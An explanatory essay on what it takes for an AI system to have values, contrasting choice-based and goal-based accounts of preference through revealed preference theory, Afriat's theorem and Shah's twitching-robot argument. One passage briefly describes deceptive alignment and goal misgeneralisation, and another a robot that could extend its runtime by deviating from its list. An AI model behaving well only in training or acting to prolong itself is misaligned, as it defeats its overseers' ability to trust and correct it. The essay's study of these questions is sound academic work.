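# What It Takes for an AI System to Have Values: Choice Orderings, Internal Goals and the Evidence from Machines

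## Two accounts of what it is to have values

To have values is, roughly, to consider some things better than others and to act accordingly. People have values, and most people would say a dog has at least some preferences. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine can have either. Much of their disagreement depends on the more basic question of what having values or preferences would consist in.

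A simple machine has a tray with room for two items, which come in three kinds, A, B and C. It always picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. It contains a table with one row for each pair, and each row lists the item to pick. No part of the machine gives A a score or holds any information about A beyond its name. Does the machine prefer A to B, and if so, does it also value A?

### The ordering in the choices

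Whatever the answer, the machine's choices form an ordering, which is a ranking that is complete and transitive. The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". A ranking is complete if, for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (if both hold, the chooser is indifferent). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. The tray machine meets both conditions, with A ranked first and C last. If the last row of its table named C instead of A, the picks would form a cycle and no item would rank first.

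The conditions can be easy to meet. A machine that always picks something automatically satisfies completeness. People find this harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids at Giza or losing the giant panda would be worse. Transitivity is also easy to satisfy when there are only three items. There are eight ways to fill in the machine's three rows, and six of them yield an ordering, so a builder who flipped a coin for each row would probably end up with one. With ten items, the table needs 45 rows and coin flips would produce an ordering about once in ten million attempts, so a consistent ranking of ten items calls for an explanation.

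Economists describe an ordering with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. For the tray machine, the numbers for A, B and C could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, or 0.5, 0 and −40. These are ordinal utilities, which means that only their order matters and the wide gap between 100 and 2 has no significance. The philosopher Daniel Hausman stresses in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility in this sense only marks an option's place in a ranking, and is neither pleasure nor something people pursue.

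An ordering does not settle how to choose between gambles. Suppose someone extends the machine so that it can take either B for certain or a ticket that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. It takes the ticket when p is above 0.8 and B when p is below that. We can set two of the utilities freely, so let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. At the switching point the two options are worth the same, so u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Another machine with the same ordering might switch at 0.1, which puts B barely above C. The two machines have the same ordinal utilities but different cardinal utilities, because the size of the gaps has a meaning on a cardinal scale. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying by 10 and adding 20 changes the values 1, 0.8 and 0 to 30, 28 and 20, but the gap between A and B is still a quarter of the gap between B and C. This works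 only if choices among gambles obey further axioms, chiefly independence: when two gambles differ in a single prize, the chooser must prefer the gamble with the preferred prize.

The observer uses the 0.8 to describe the machine, which may itself contain only a longer table. *Values*, an introduction to the topic from agent foundations (the theoretical study of what makes something an agent), makes the same point about orderings in general. A system can move the world toward higher-ranked states without containing any representation of the ranking.

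### Choices alone, or something behind them

On the ordering-based account, preferring A to B is just choosing A over B, or being disposed to, as part of a pattern that ranks the options. By this definition, the tray machine prefers A. One could extend the account to values by adding that a value is an unusually broad and stable preference of this kind.

The choice-based account is attractive because anyone can check it. It applies in the same way to a person, a firm, a pigeon and a program, without settling what goes on inside them, and it underlies the revealed preference theory of economics. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that re-describe what people do. They reject this view, but others defend it. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants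 that a modeller needs some facts about an agent's mind to say which options the agent is choosing between, but holds that the preferences themselves can still be facts about behaviour.

On the goal-based account, a system has preferences or values only if it has an internal state that represents or sets what to achieve and that guides its choices. Such a state may be an internal standard of value, which grades outcomes or actions as better or worse and whose grades help cause what the system does. The tray machine has no such state, because its table lists picks but not what they are for.

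People find this account attractive because it lets preferences explain choices. If a preference is only a pattern of picks, then "it picked A because it prefers A" means almost the same as "it picked A because it picks A". Dietrich and List give an example of a more satisfying explanation, in which Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. If Starbucks has run out, his trip was a mistake given what he wanted. To call it a mistake, we have to refer to his desire for coffee and his false belief, both of which lie behind the choice.

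Dietrich and List call their view mentalism. Since the best theories of decision-making contain preference orderings, they argue, economists should take preferences to be real, just as physicists take quarks to be real. But mentalism still leaves open whether the tray machine has preferences. Dietrich and List identify mental states by the role they play, and they deny that a theory of choice reduces to a theory of brain tissue. By the same reasoning, an engineer who opens the machine and finds no scores may have looked at the wrong level, since the table as a whole might play the role of motivating the picks. Defenders of the goal-based account then have to specify what else a preference needs. An internal ranking rule seems insufficient. A machine that always picked the label nearest the start of the alphabet would rank a thousand items consistently, but hardly anyone would say it considered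 some items better than others.

Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that what produces the disposition can differ from one system to another. He rejects the choice between patterns and mental states. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, replies to both Guala and Thoma, maintaining that preferences in economics are evaluations that a subject makes. The debate is therefore still open even for human shoppers.

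### Preference, goal, desire and value

Some of the difficulty comes from the terminology. A preference ranks one option against another from some agent's standpoint. Economists usually mean a total ranking, which takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. In Hausman's example, Bonnie would enjoy going out with her friends but stays home because she has promised to babysit. In everyday speech, we would say she preferred to go out, but an economist would say she preferred to stay home, because a total ranking includes her promise.

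A goal is a condition to bring about or maintain. The section *Preference* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold at the end (Sam has his coffee), from maintenance goals, which must hold throughout (the robot hurts nobody). A goal alone ranks very little, since it only separates the states that satisfy it from those that do not.

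Desire is the most contested of these words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire tea is to be disposed to get oneself some, and any pleasant feelings about tea are a side effect. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* gives a common technical definition based on "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire moves its holder to make the world match it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states, and concludes that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with them. The tray machine has no target state, so it meets this definition only if it has a ranking, and that depends on whether a ranking must exist anywhere outside an observer's notes.

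Showing that a system has preferences may not settle whether it has values. A ranking does not show that anything in it is good, since a prisoner who must choose among three punishments will rank them too. One proposal in the literature on preference logic counts a thing as good if it is better than its own absence, but the tray machine never has the option of taking nothing. Values also supply reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a bare ranking loses the content of evaluative concepts. If two employees turn down the same job offer, one from loyalty and the other from fear, their choices look identical. Wanting may also differ from valuing, as with an addict who wants a drug and wishes that he did not. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) lists the relation of desire to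 preference and its relation to value as separate questions. A defender of the ordering-based account can reply that a wide enough range of choices, with "neither" among the options, would bring out most of these differences.

### Three objectives for one robot

"The robot's objective" is also ambiguous. Suppose a robot carries coffee around an office. The specified objective is the reward its engineers write, which is one point for every full cup that reaches the right desk. They train the robot in a building where every desk stands on blue carpet and every corridor is grey. The learned objective is the internal state that this training produces, which steers the robot, once it has a cup on board, towards the blue carpet around the right desk. If a visitor who has never seen the code then logs a month of trips and works out a utility function that the trips maximise, that function is the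 derived objective.

All of them agree in this building, but if somebody lays blue carpet in the corridor outside a desk, the robot may stop there with the cup and earn no points. The visitor could not have ruled this out from the log, because a month of trips to carpeted desks fits "bring cups to desks" and "bring cups to blue carpet" equally well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from a policy (the full rule for what a system does in each situation) to a reward, is ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

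Each objective can also exist without the others. Before the robot has been trained or has moved, its reward is already in a file, but there is no learned state and there are no trips to analyse. After training, the engineers can delete the file and leave the robot in a crate. The controller still holds the learned state, although the reward is gone and nobody has logged a trip. If a technician then wipes the controller and loads a list of random wheel turns, the robot has neither a reward nor a goal, but the visitor can still derive a utility function from its path.

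*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws similar distinctions between a base objective, a mesa-objective and a behavioral objective. The mesa-objective is a narrower notion than the learned objective, because only a system that runs its own optimization process has one, and the coffee robot's state might steer it without one. The behavioral objective is so broad a notion that arguably bricks and bottle caps have one, namely the function that gives 1 to whatever the thing does and 0 to everything else.

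What the engineers want is a separate question. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. For example, a designer who wrote "one point per cup" presumably hadn't considered a situation where the robot could save four seconds by knocking over a passer-by.

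Whether a system has a standard is a separate question from where the standard came from. Suppose the engineers compute the best sequence of wheel turns for Monday's orders on a laboratory computer and load only the sequence into the robot. The robot then contains no standard, although one shaped its every movement. If they instead load a module that scores possible routes, and the robot takes the route with the highest score, it contains a standard that came entirely from outside. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values", because an AI system does not produce its own components and would do nothing to restore its own supply of resources. Someone could accept this argument about origins and needs and still hold that the scoring module guides the robot. An outside origin cannot be disqualifying by itself,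 since people take many of their values from parents and teachers. The paper's case rests on the claim that real values grow out of a system's need to maintain itself, which is a stronger condition than the goal-based account imposes.

### Prediction, safety and welfare

For the tray machine, the choice of account may make no observable difference. Dietrich and List concede that when choices are consistent and carry no risk, exactly one ordering fits them, and that one might then regard its status as mainly a metaphysical question. The question becomes practical when somebody has to predict a choice outside the record. If someone puts a new item, D, on the tray, a table with three rows doesn't determine a choice, whereas a machine that scored items by weight could still make one. Dietrich and List borrow a human case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium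 and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone he takes the small one, and at home he would take the largest. No ordering of the apples fits what he does at dinner. A rule of politeness fits, and so does a complicated preference for apples-in-company, and these explanations may lead to different predictions about what he does next.

Arguments about AI safety often begin by attributing a goal to the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers typically describe two worries, deceptive alignment and goal misgeneralisation, as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system carries a goal from training into new situations where it no longer fits what people wanted. The existence of a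 merely derived utility function is no cause for alarm, because one can be derived even for a brick. A learned objective that keeps steering the system in new circumstances is more serious, and whether a given system has one is an empirical question. But a defender of the ordering-based account can still worry about a system with no internal goal, because a pattern of harmful choices that holds across enough situations is dangerous whatever produces it.

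Claims about AI welfare also depend on the answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes desires and goals as internal states that shape behaviour and are a significant component of welfare, but for its own purposes assumes that the appearance of consistent goals is what matters. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests, and applies words like "interest" and "compulsion" to a model's conduct while staying neutral on whether mental states explain it. If consistent choice suffices for preference, and frustrating any preference is a harm, then keeping A off the tray does the machine a small wrong. Most people will find that absurd. They can avoid the conclusion by holding that preference requires more than consistent choice, or by denying that every preference counts towards welfare. Even among philosophers who tie well-being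 to preferences, few hold that satisfying just any preference contributes to it.

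## Preference as consistent choice in a shopper's purchases

Economists developed the ordering-based account largely by thinking about shoppers. Anyone with a record of a shopper's purchases and a price list can work out what else she could have bought for the same money. By the 1930s economists had mostly stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure and used a ranking of options instead, but nobody could observe the ranking either. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases themselves, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala). He planned to impose one consistency condition on what people buy and derive the standard results about demand from it.

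### The weak axiom

Suppose a shopper buys only jam and honey, and let (1, 4) mean one jar of jam and four jars of honey. In the first week jam costs $1 a jar and honey costs $2. She buys (1, 4) for $9, although (4, 1) would have cost only $6. Economists say she has revealed a preference for (1, 4) over (4, 1), because she could have afforded either and chose (1, 4). In the second week the two prices are swapped. She buys (4, 1) for $9, although (1, 4) would have cost only $6, and so reveals the opposite preference.

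The weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. If a shopper buys basket x when she can afford a different basket y, she must not buy y when she can afford x. Let p be the prices at which she buys x and q the prices at which she buys y, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. The axiom requires that if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y. Here p·x is $9 and p·y is $6, so x would have to cost more than $9 in the second week, but it costs $6.

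If she always prefers more jars to fewer, no utility function can describe both purchases. In the first week her $9 would also have bought (7, 1), which is (4, 1) plus three more jars of jam. She bought (1, 4) instead, so (1, 4) must rank at least as high as (7, 1), and therefore above (4, 1). In the second week she bought (4, 1) when she could have had (1, 7), so by the same reasoning (4, 1) must rank above (1, 4). Without the assumption that she prefers more jars, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

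The violation alone doesn't show why she chose inconsistently. Each week she mostly bought whichever item cost more, so she may take a high price as a sign of quality, or she may enjoy serving expensive things to guests. Her tastes may also have changed over the week, or she may have grabbed jars without looking.

Passing the test can mean just as little. If the prices had stayed at (1, 2) while her budget rose to $20, she could have spent the $20 on anything without breaking the axiom, because she could not have afforded a $20 basket the week before.

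### From receipts to a utility function

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can't detect a cycle that appears only across three or more. Suppose the shop also sells marmalade, and in each of three weeks a customer spends $4 on two jars of different kinds.

| Week | Price of jam, honey, marmalade | Jam and marmalade | Jam and honey | Honey and marmalade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2, $3 | **$4 (bought)** | $3 | $5 |
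| 2 | $3, $1, $2 | $5 | **$4 (bought)** | $3 |
| 3 | $2, $3, $1 | $3 | $5 | **$4 (bought)** |

No two weeks conflict. In week 1 he buys jam and marmalade when he could have bought jam and honey. In week 2 he buys jam and honey, but jam and marmalade costs $5 that week and he can't afford it. Taken together, though, his purchases rank the pairs in a circle: jam and marmalade above jam and honey, jam and honey above honey and marmalade, and honey and marmalade above jam and marmalade.

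Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, excludes cycles of any length. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Houthakker recovered everything ordinal utility theory implies about demand, which Samuelson's axiom had not quite done. Samuelson had written in 1938 that he could not see why the missing part was important, but after Houthakker's proof he said he had always wanted a theory with all of those implications.

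Houthakker's result concerns a shopper's whole pattern of demand, which no observer ever has. In 1967 Sydney Afriat gave a condition that can be checked on a finite set of purchases. Economists now call it the generalised axiom, and it resembles the strong axiom but allows ties. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, the shopper must never buy y when x costs strictly less. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases meets this condition exactly when some utility function that increases with quantity reaches its highest affordable value at every purchase.

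Afriat also gave a way to build the function. For each purchase t, let x_t be the basket and p_t the prices. We look for a utility level u_t and a positive weight λ_t, which stands for the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every two purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

In words, the utility of basket s can exceed that of basket t by no more than the value of the extra money s would have cost when the shopper bought t. Each time the jam and honey shopper bought a basket, the other would have cost $3 less. The two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both weights are positive.

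Her neighbour is more consistent. At prices (1, 2) he buys (5, 2), and at prices (2, 1) he buys (2, 5). Each basket costs him $9 and would have cost $12 in the other week. We can set both utility levels to 0 and both weights to 1, and with j for jars of jam and h for jars of honey Afriat's construction gives

U(j, h) = the smaller of j + 2h − 9 and 2j + h − 9.

Any basket he could afford in the first week has j + 2h of at most 9, so its utility is at most 0. The basket he bought has a utility of exactly 0. The same holds in the second week, so he has shopped as if he were maximising U.

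The shopper need not ever have thought about U. It is a derived objective, like the function that the office visitor worked out from the coffee robot's trips, and it isn't the only one available. If we set u₁ to 1 instead of 0, the first expression becomes j + 2h − 8, and the new function fits both receipts equally well. But it ranks (5, 2) above (2, 5), whereas U ranks them equal. Raising u₂ instead would rank (2, 5) higher. The receipts can't settle the ranking because he never had to choose between the two baskets. Economists still find such functions useful for predicting purchases at new prices, and Beck notes the irony that a programme to get rid of utility ended up supplying the tools for constructing it.

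The derived utility function may also reverse the chooser's own ranking of the options. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man who knows clearly what makes him happy. Because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, he always chooses the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so a utility function describes them. They also describe someone who receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he hasn't read the files and just likes whichever is on top.

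### What "she prefers" might mean

When an economist says that a shopper prefers jam to honey, the claim may only summarize her actual choices. It may instead describe a disposition to choose jam if given the choice, whether or not she ever is. Or it may describe a mental state that helps explain why she chooses jam. Economists can use Afriat's methods under any of these readings. Dietrich and List draw a related distinction between the thesis that economists should use only choices as evidence and the thesis that economics is only about choices. They note that archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only receipts as evidence and still be studying minds.

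If preference only summarizes actual choices, it covers very little. A person who has never had to decide between bran flakes and toast would have no preference between them. The problem is worse in game theory, where players need preferences over outcomes that none of them can bring about alone. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players like it best when they both pick a, second best when they both pick b, and least when their picks differ. When the other player picks a, the first can choose whether to match, but he never has a choice between "both a" and "both b". We still want to say that both players would be better off at "both a". Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks that game theory shows especially clearly why economists can't avoid subjective states, and he recommends giving up revealed preference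 altogether.

Treating preferences as dispositions to choose handles these cases better. The player would pick "both a" if someone offered him the two outcomes, and the neighbour might take (5, 2) over (2, 5) if a friend offered her both. But the player would have to believe that the offer was genuine, and this dependence on belief is the most common objection to both behavioural readings.

### Romeo in the tomb

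Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, illustrates the objection with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo thinks Juliet is dead, so he takes poison and dies. She has only drunk a potion that imitates death, so he could have eloped with her instead. If preference is choice, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is obviously false. Defining preference as a disposition to choose does not solve the problem by itself, because Romeo would make the same choice every time as long as he believed she was dead.

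People with different preferences can also make the same choice. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. Sometimes a false belief is the better explanation of an odd pattern of choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a gambler who, after six heads in a row, arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After a run of tails, he wants the opposite. It is simpler to suppose that he thinks the other side is "due" than that he has an exotic taste for blueberries won when the coin changes sides. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* adds that this explanation lets us use his bets to infer what he wants, which seems to be blueberries.

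So an observer needs to know what people believe before she can infer their preferences from their choices. As Guala points out, she could infer their beliefs from their choices only if she already knew their preferences, so the behaviourist's reasoning is circular.

How much the Romeo problem matters in practice is less clear. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's book, Decancq observes that most empirical work deals with situations in which beliefs stay fixed, and doubts that it makes much difference to economists' daily work. He may well be right about clearly labelled jars of jam. A shopper who takes a high price as a sign of quality is a harder case, because her beliefs about what is in the jars change with the price.

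Thoma answers the objection by using the chooser's beliefs to define the options, subject to two conditions that Beck sets out. The description of the options should match the chooser's beliefs about them, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. It should also include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change a choice. Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so on this account he chose death over life without her, which is not a strange preference.

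Hausman objects that on this proposal Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, because one picks Bella Napoli when he could have had Vesuvio and the other picks it when he thinks he couldn't. An observer can't see this difference, so the objects of choice have become unobservable even if the preferences haven't. The objection seems right, and it means Thoma's theory is no longer the one Samuelson's more radical followers wanted, though it may still be a coherent theory of preference.

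Beck objects to Thoma's second condition by asking why a description should include some believed features and leave out others. The natural answer is that it includes the ones the chooser cares about, but this reintroduces information about motives. Thoma could reply that we can discover that a feature changes someone's choices without knowing why, just as we can find out which key opens a lock without taking the lock apart. I think the problem is instead that the condition allows too much, which choices from menus illustrate.

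### The dinner guest and the menu

Sen's polite dinner guest chooses the medium apple from three, but the small one once the largest is removed. This breaks a condition called contraction consistency, which requires that someone who chooses an item from a set still choose it when only other items are removed. Rubinstein and Salant note that when we know someone's single choice from every possible set, a ranking fits those choices if and only if they meet this condition.

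A ranking does fit his choices if the options are described differently. If the options are "the largest apple left", "the second largest" and "the third largest", and he ranks the second largest first, he takes the medium apple from three and the small apple from two. This description also explains why he chooses that way, since it is rude to take the last big apple from a shared bowl but not to take a medium one beside it.

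The same treatment would remove the conflict between the jam and honey shopper's two purchases, by counting "four jars of honey when honey is expensive" and "four jars of honey when honey is cheap" as different goods. Thoma's second condition seems to require this description, since the price does change what she picks. But if every systematic reversal counts as evidence of a further relevant feature, hardly anyone will ever violate the weak axiom, and an observer willing to add enough features can describe any behaviour as maximising something.

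An economist therefore has to decide which differences between options to recognise. A mentalist can do so by asking why the shopper chose the jars she did. If she enjoys serving expensive honey, the price belongs in the description of the options. If she was guessing at quality, her belief about the contents explains the choice. If she grabbed the jars without looking, she made a mistake, and the economist should not redescribe the options to hide it. A behaviourist can collect more choices, for instance by telling her truthfully that all the jars are of equal quality and watching what she does next. This would often distinguish the explanations, although it works by changing her beliefs.

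### Whether a preference can explain a choice

If a preference is only a pattern of choices, it is hard to see how it could explain any of them. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) considers two objections. The first is that the explanation is circular. The second is that a science should give causal explanations where it can, and a pattern of purchases doesn't cause the purchases that make it up. Vredenburgh answers both by rejecting the view of explanation behind them. On a unificationist view, explaining something roughly means bringing it, along with much else, under a small number of general patterns. A single utility function that fits the purchases on five hundred receipts would then explain each purchase, without any claim about what went on in the shopper's head.

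This is a reasonable defence of explanations that cover many choices, but it is less helpful for working out how to change what the shopper does. For that we need causes, and Beck examines an attempt to find them in choices alone. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that bears on Y, would change Y. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea. If she obeys the independence axiom, she also chooses a coin flip for coffee over a coin flip for tea. A behaviourist might say that her first choice causes her second. To test this, we have to change the first choice while leaving everything else about her alone, say by jogging her arm so that she picks up the tea. Whatever normally leads her to choose coffee is still there, so she will presumably still choose the coin flip for coffee. To change the second choice, we would have to change something that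 causes both.

The behaviourist can object that a jogged arm isn't a choice, and that any real change in the shopper's first choice would also be a change in its causes. Beck grants this but then asks how the position differs from functionalism, the view that a preference is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role.

Thoma also has an argument against the mentalists. She imagines drinking coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Decision theory can treat her as consistent only if her preferences concern options such as "tea before an important meeting". Ordinary desires are much coarser, and there is little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before choosing. She concludes that the preferences in decision theory are not the mental states of everyday psychology. Hausman replies that her choices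 are no more finely grained than her desires, because she has only drunk coffee one day and tea the next. Both sides need an idealisation to supply the detail.

Beck answers that everyday psychology doesn't have to define the role a preference plays. The whole mechanism that leads the shopper to choose coffee on quiet days and tea on busy ones could count as the preference, even if most of it never reaches consciousness. He then imagines that we have observed her only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarize those choices perfectly, but it would be false as a claim about the mechanism, as we would see when she chose tea on the day of her next important meeting. Beck argues that a claim about the mechanism explains more than a summary does because it rules out more.

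The example is a stronger objection to the view that preferences summarise actual choices than to the view that they are dispositions to choose. Someone who says she is disposed to take coffee over tea every day has also made a false claim, without mentioning a mechanism. A case that Beck takes from Guala is harder for the dispositional view. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony would contribute if he expected others to and Vince wouldn't. But we can guess this from Tony's regret before anyone's contribution changes, and Beck thinks the behaviourist has no simple account of why the regret is evidence.

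### Preferences as real unobservables

Dietrich and List base their comparison of preferences with quarks on a general rule for science. They argue that in any normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever the best theories are committed to exists, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, the rule applies to the preference relations in its models.

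In Dietrich and List's sense, a theory is committed only to what appears in every acceptable interpretation of it. Their argument therefore doesn't require anyone to believe in the exact numbers in a utility function, since functions that differ only in their zero and unit describe the same choices. The neighbour's receipts are a harder case, because the utility functions that fit them differ even on which of his two baskets is better. Dietrich and List would say that this lack of evidence does not show that there is no fact about which he prefers. We can look for more evidence by asking him or by offering him both baskets for free.

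A behaviourist is most likely to object to the step from a relation in the theory to a state of mind. The relation could be real in the way average rainfall is, as a fact about many events rather than a further cause of them. Dietrich and List answer that if something motivates action, that is a sign that it is a mental state. This is persuasive for a human shopper, because we have other reasons to think that something in her motivates what she buys. It is weaker as a test of whether an unfamiliar chooser has preferences, because a utility function that fits its choices does not by itself show that any one state inside it motivates them.

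In a related objection, the philosopher Christopher Clarke argues that functionalists' hypotheses amount only to claims about which circumstances lead to which choices, unless functionalists restrict what counts as a cognitive variable in ways they would not welcome. He also thinks they commit themselves to risky claims about how readily a person's dispositions to choose could change. If Clarke is right on the first point, functionalist mentalism and the dispositional reading are much closer than their defenders suppose.

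### One disposition, many causes

Guala compares the dispositions he calls preferences to the solubility of salt. People knew that salt dissolves in water long before they knew about ions, and we can likewise state someone's preference without specifying what connects their circumstances to their behaviour.

The psychological cause of a consistent choice can vary even within one person. Tony once got sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers it, his stomach turns and he refuses. On a later occasion he feels no nausea, but he remembers the illness and decides not to eat it. After that he refuses out of habit. Guala says it is correct to credit him with the same preference throughout.

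The causes of a choice pattern vary more between choosers of different kinds. Suppose a car buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and saves effort by always taking whichever of two cars wins on more counts. For some sets of three cars, he will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A hiring committee can end up with the same cycle. If one member ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith, then by majority vote Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, while the committee's comes from its voting rule. Changing that rule might remove the committee's cycle, but teaching the committee to think harder about its options would not.

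Economists apply the theory to committees and firms, and biologists apply it to animals, which is a good reason not to define preference by the psychology of individual people. Guala cites experiments in which mice worked for different kinds of water and their efforts followed a regular demand curve, and others in which hermit crabs tolerated electric shocks more readily to keep a good shell than a poor one. Researchers have recently run revealed preference tests on AI systems too. Hausman accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, and he now limits his own account, on which preferences are evaluations, to humans.

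Beck rejects the revival of behaviourism but not its methods. He notes that functionalism shares some of the advantages Thoma claims for treating the mind as a black box, since it also covers choosers who work in different ways and lets economists work without waiting for neuroscience. He wants to abandon the claim that preferences are only patterns of choice, along with the rule that economists should look at no other evidence. His case is very strong against the view that preferences summarise actual choices, but less decisive against the view that they are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs. A behaviourist who admits beliefs and a functionalist who does not examine the mechanisms behind choice will make many of the same predictions.

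### A chooser with no inner ranking

The two readings differ on when the tray machine, whose table lists only a pick for each pair of items, has preferences. If preferences summarise actual choices, the machine has none when it leaves the workshop, and it acquires a preference for A over B the first time it picks A when B is also on the tray. If preferences are dispositions to choose, it has three as soon as its builder fills in the table, and it would keep them even if nobody ever switched it on.

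Guala's account of preferences as dispositions may require somewhat more than consistent choice. He says we know mice and crabs have preferences because their behaviour shifts systematically as costs and benefits vary, and he doesn't count a cocaine habit as a preference if no change in price would affect it. The tray machine picks A over B however much work A takes, so by this test it looks more like the habit. But a builder could add rows to its table so that it took A when A needed up to ten seconds of work and B otherwise. The machine would then trade one thing against another as the crab does, but it would still contain only a longer table.

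On Hausman's account, the machine has no preferences of the human kind with either table, because it evaluates nothing. Functionalists who hold that the table plays the motivating role agree with the dispositional reading about this machine, much as Clarke would predict. Rubinstein and Salant consider treating a chooser as a robot that receives a description of the options and returns one of them. They grant that its choices may be perfectly consistent, but say that this consistency would have no mental meaning. It would show only that the robot's choice doesn't depend on how the decision is split into steps. For example, the robot would end up with the same item whether it chose among A, B and C at once or first decided whether to take C and, if not, chose between A and B.

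## Why a twitching robot maximises some utility function

An economist can present any shopper as consistent by describing the options finely enough. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an extreme example of this, a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can suppose that its motors follow a fixed list of movements. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function, even though nothing in it represents a result to bring about and hardly anyone would say that it has a goal.

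Shah was criticising a line of reasoning about very intelligent AI systems. It begins with coherence arguments, according to which an agent will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return unless it maximises expected utility (the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). A system much cleverer than people would presumably avoid such losses, or at least any that people could spot, so it would maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the next step as the claim that maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal, namely whatever has the most utility. A very capable system with the wrong goal could then be a serious danger.

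### One point for the right twitches

Suppose the robot runs for three seconds and twitches its left or right arm in each. There are eight possible histories, and its list reads left, left, right. Let π stand for the robot's policy. The function is

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The history left, left, right has a utility of 1, and the other seven possible histories have a utility of 0. The robot produces left, left, right, so it maximises this utility function.

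The result also holds when chance is involved. Suppose a lamp lights red with probability 0.3 and green otherwise, and a second robot twitches left after red and right after green. Its expected utility for one twitch is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. If it always twitched left, its expected utility would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. No policy can do better than 1, because no history has a utility above 1.

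Shah's version gave a point for each prescribed twitch, but following the list may not maximise that score if the robot can prolong its life. Suppose its list prescribes a left twitch every second, and its battery lasts three seconds. If it starts with a right twitch instead, it lands on a charger and runs for ten seconds. Following the list earns 3 points, whereas one wrong twitch followed by nine correct ones earns 9. The all-or-nothing function avoids this problem because a single wrong twitch reduces the total to 0.

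Other functions fit the robot too. Grace points out that it might care about how the whole universe unfolds and happen to favour the one course that includes these twitches. Or it might be indifferent between all results, in which case every history has the same utility and anything the robot does maximises utility.

### From a utility function to a goal

Shah concludes that we can't infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because every system does so and only some have goals. He relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed", which excludes the twitching robot, an agent that always takes the option labelled A, and an agent that acts at random.

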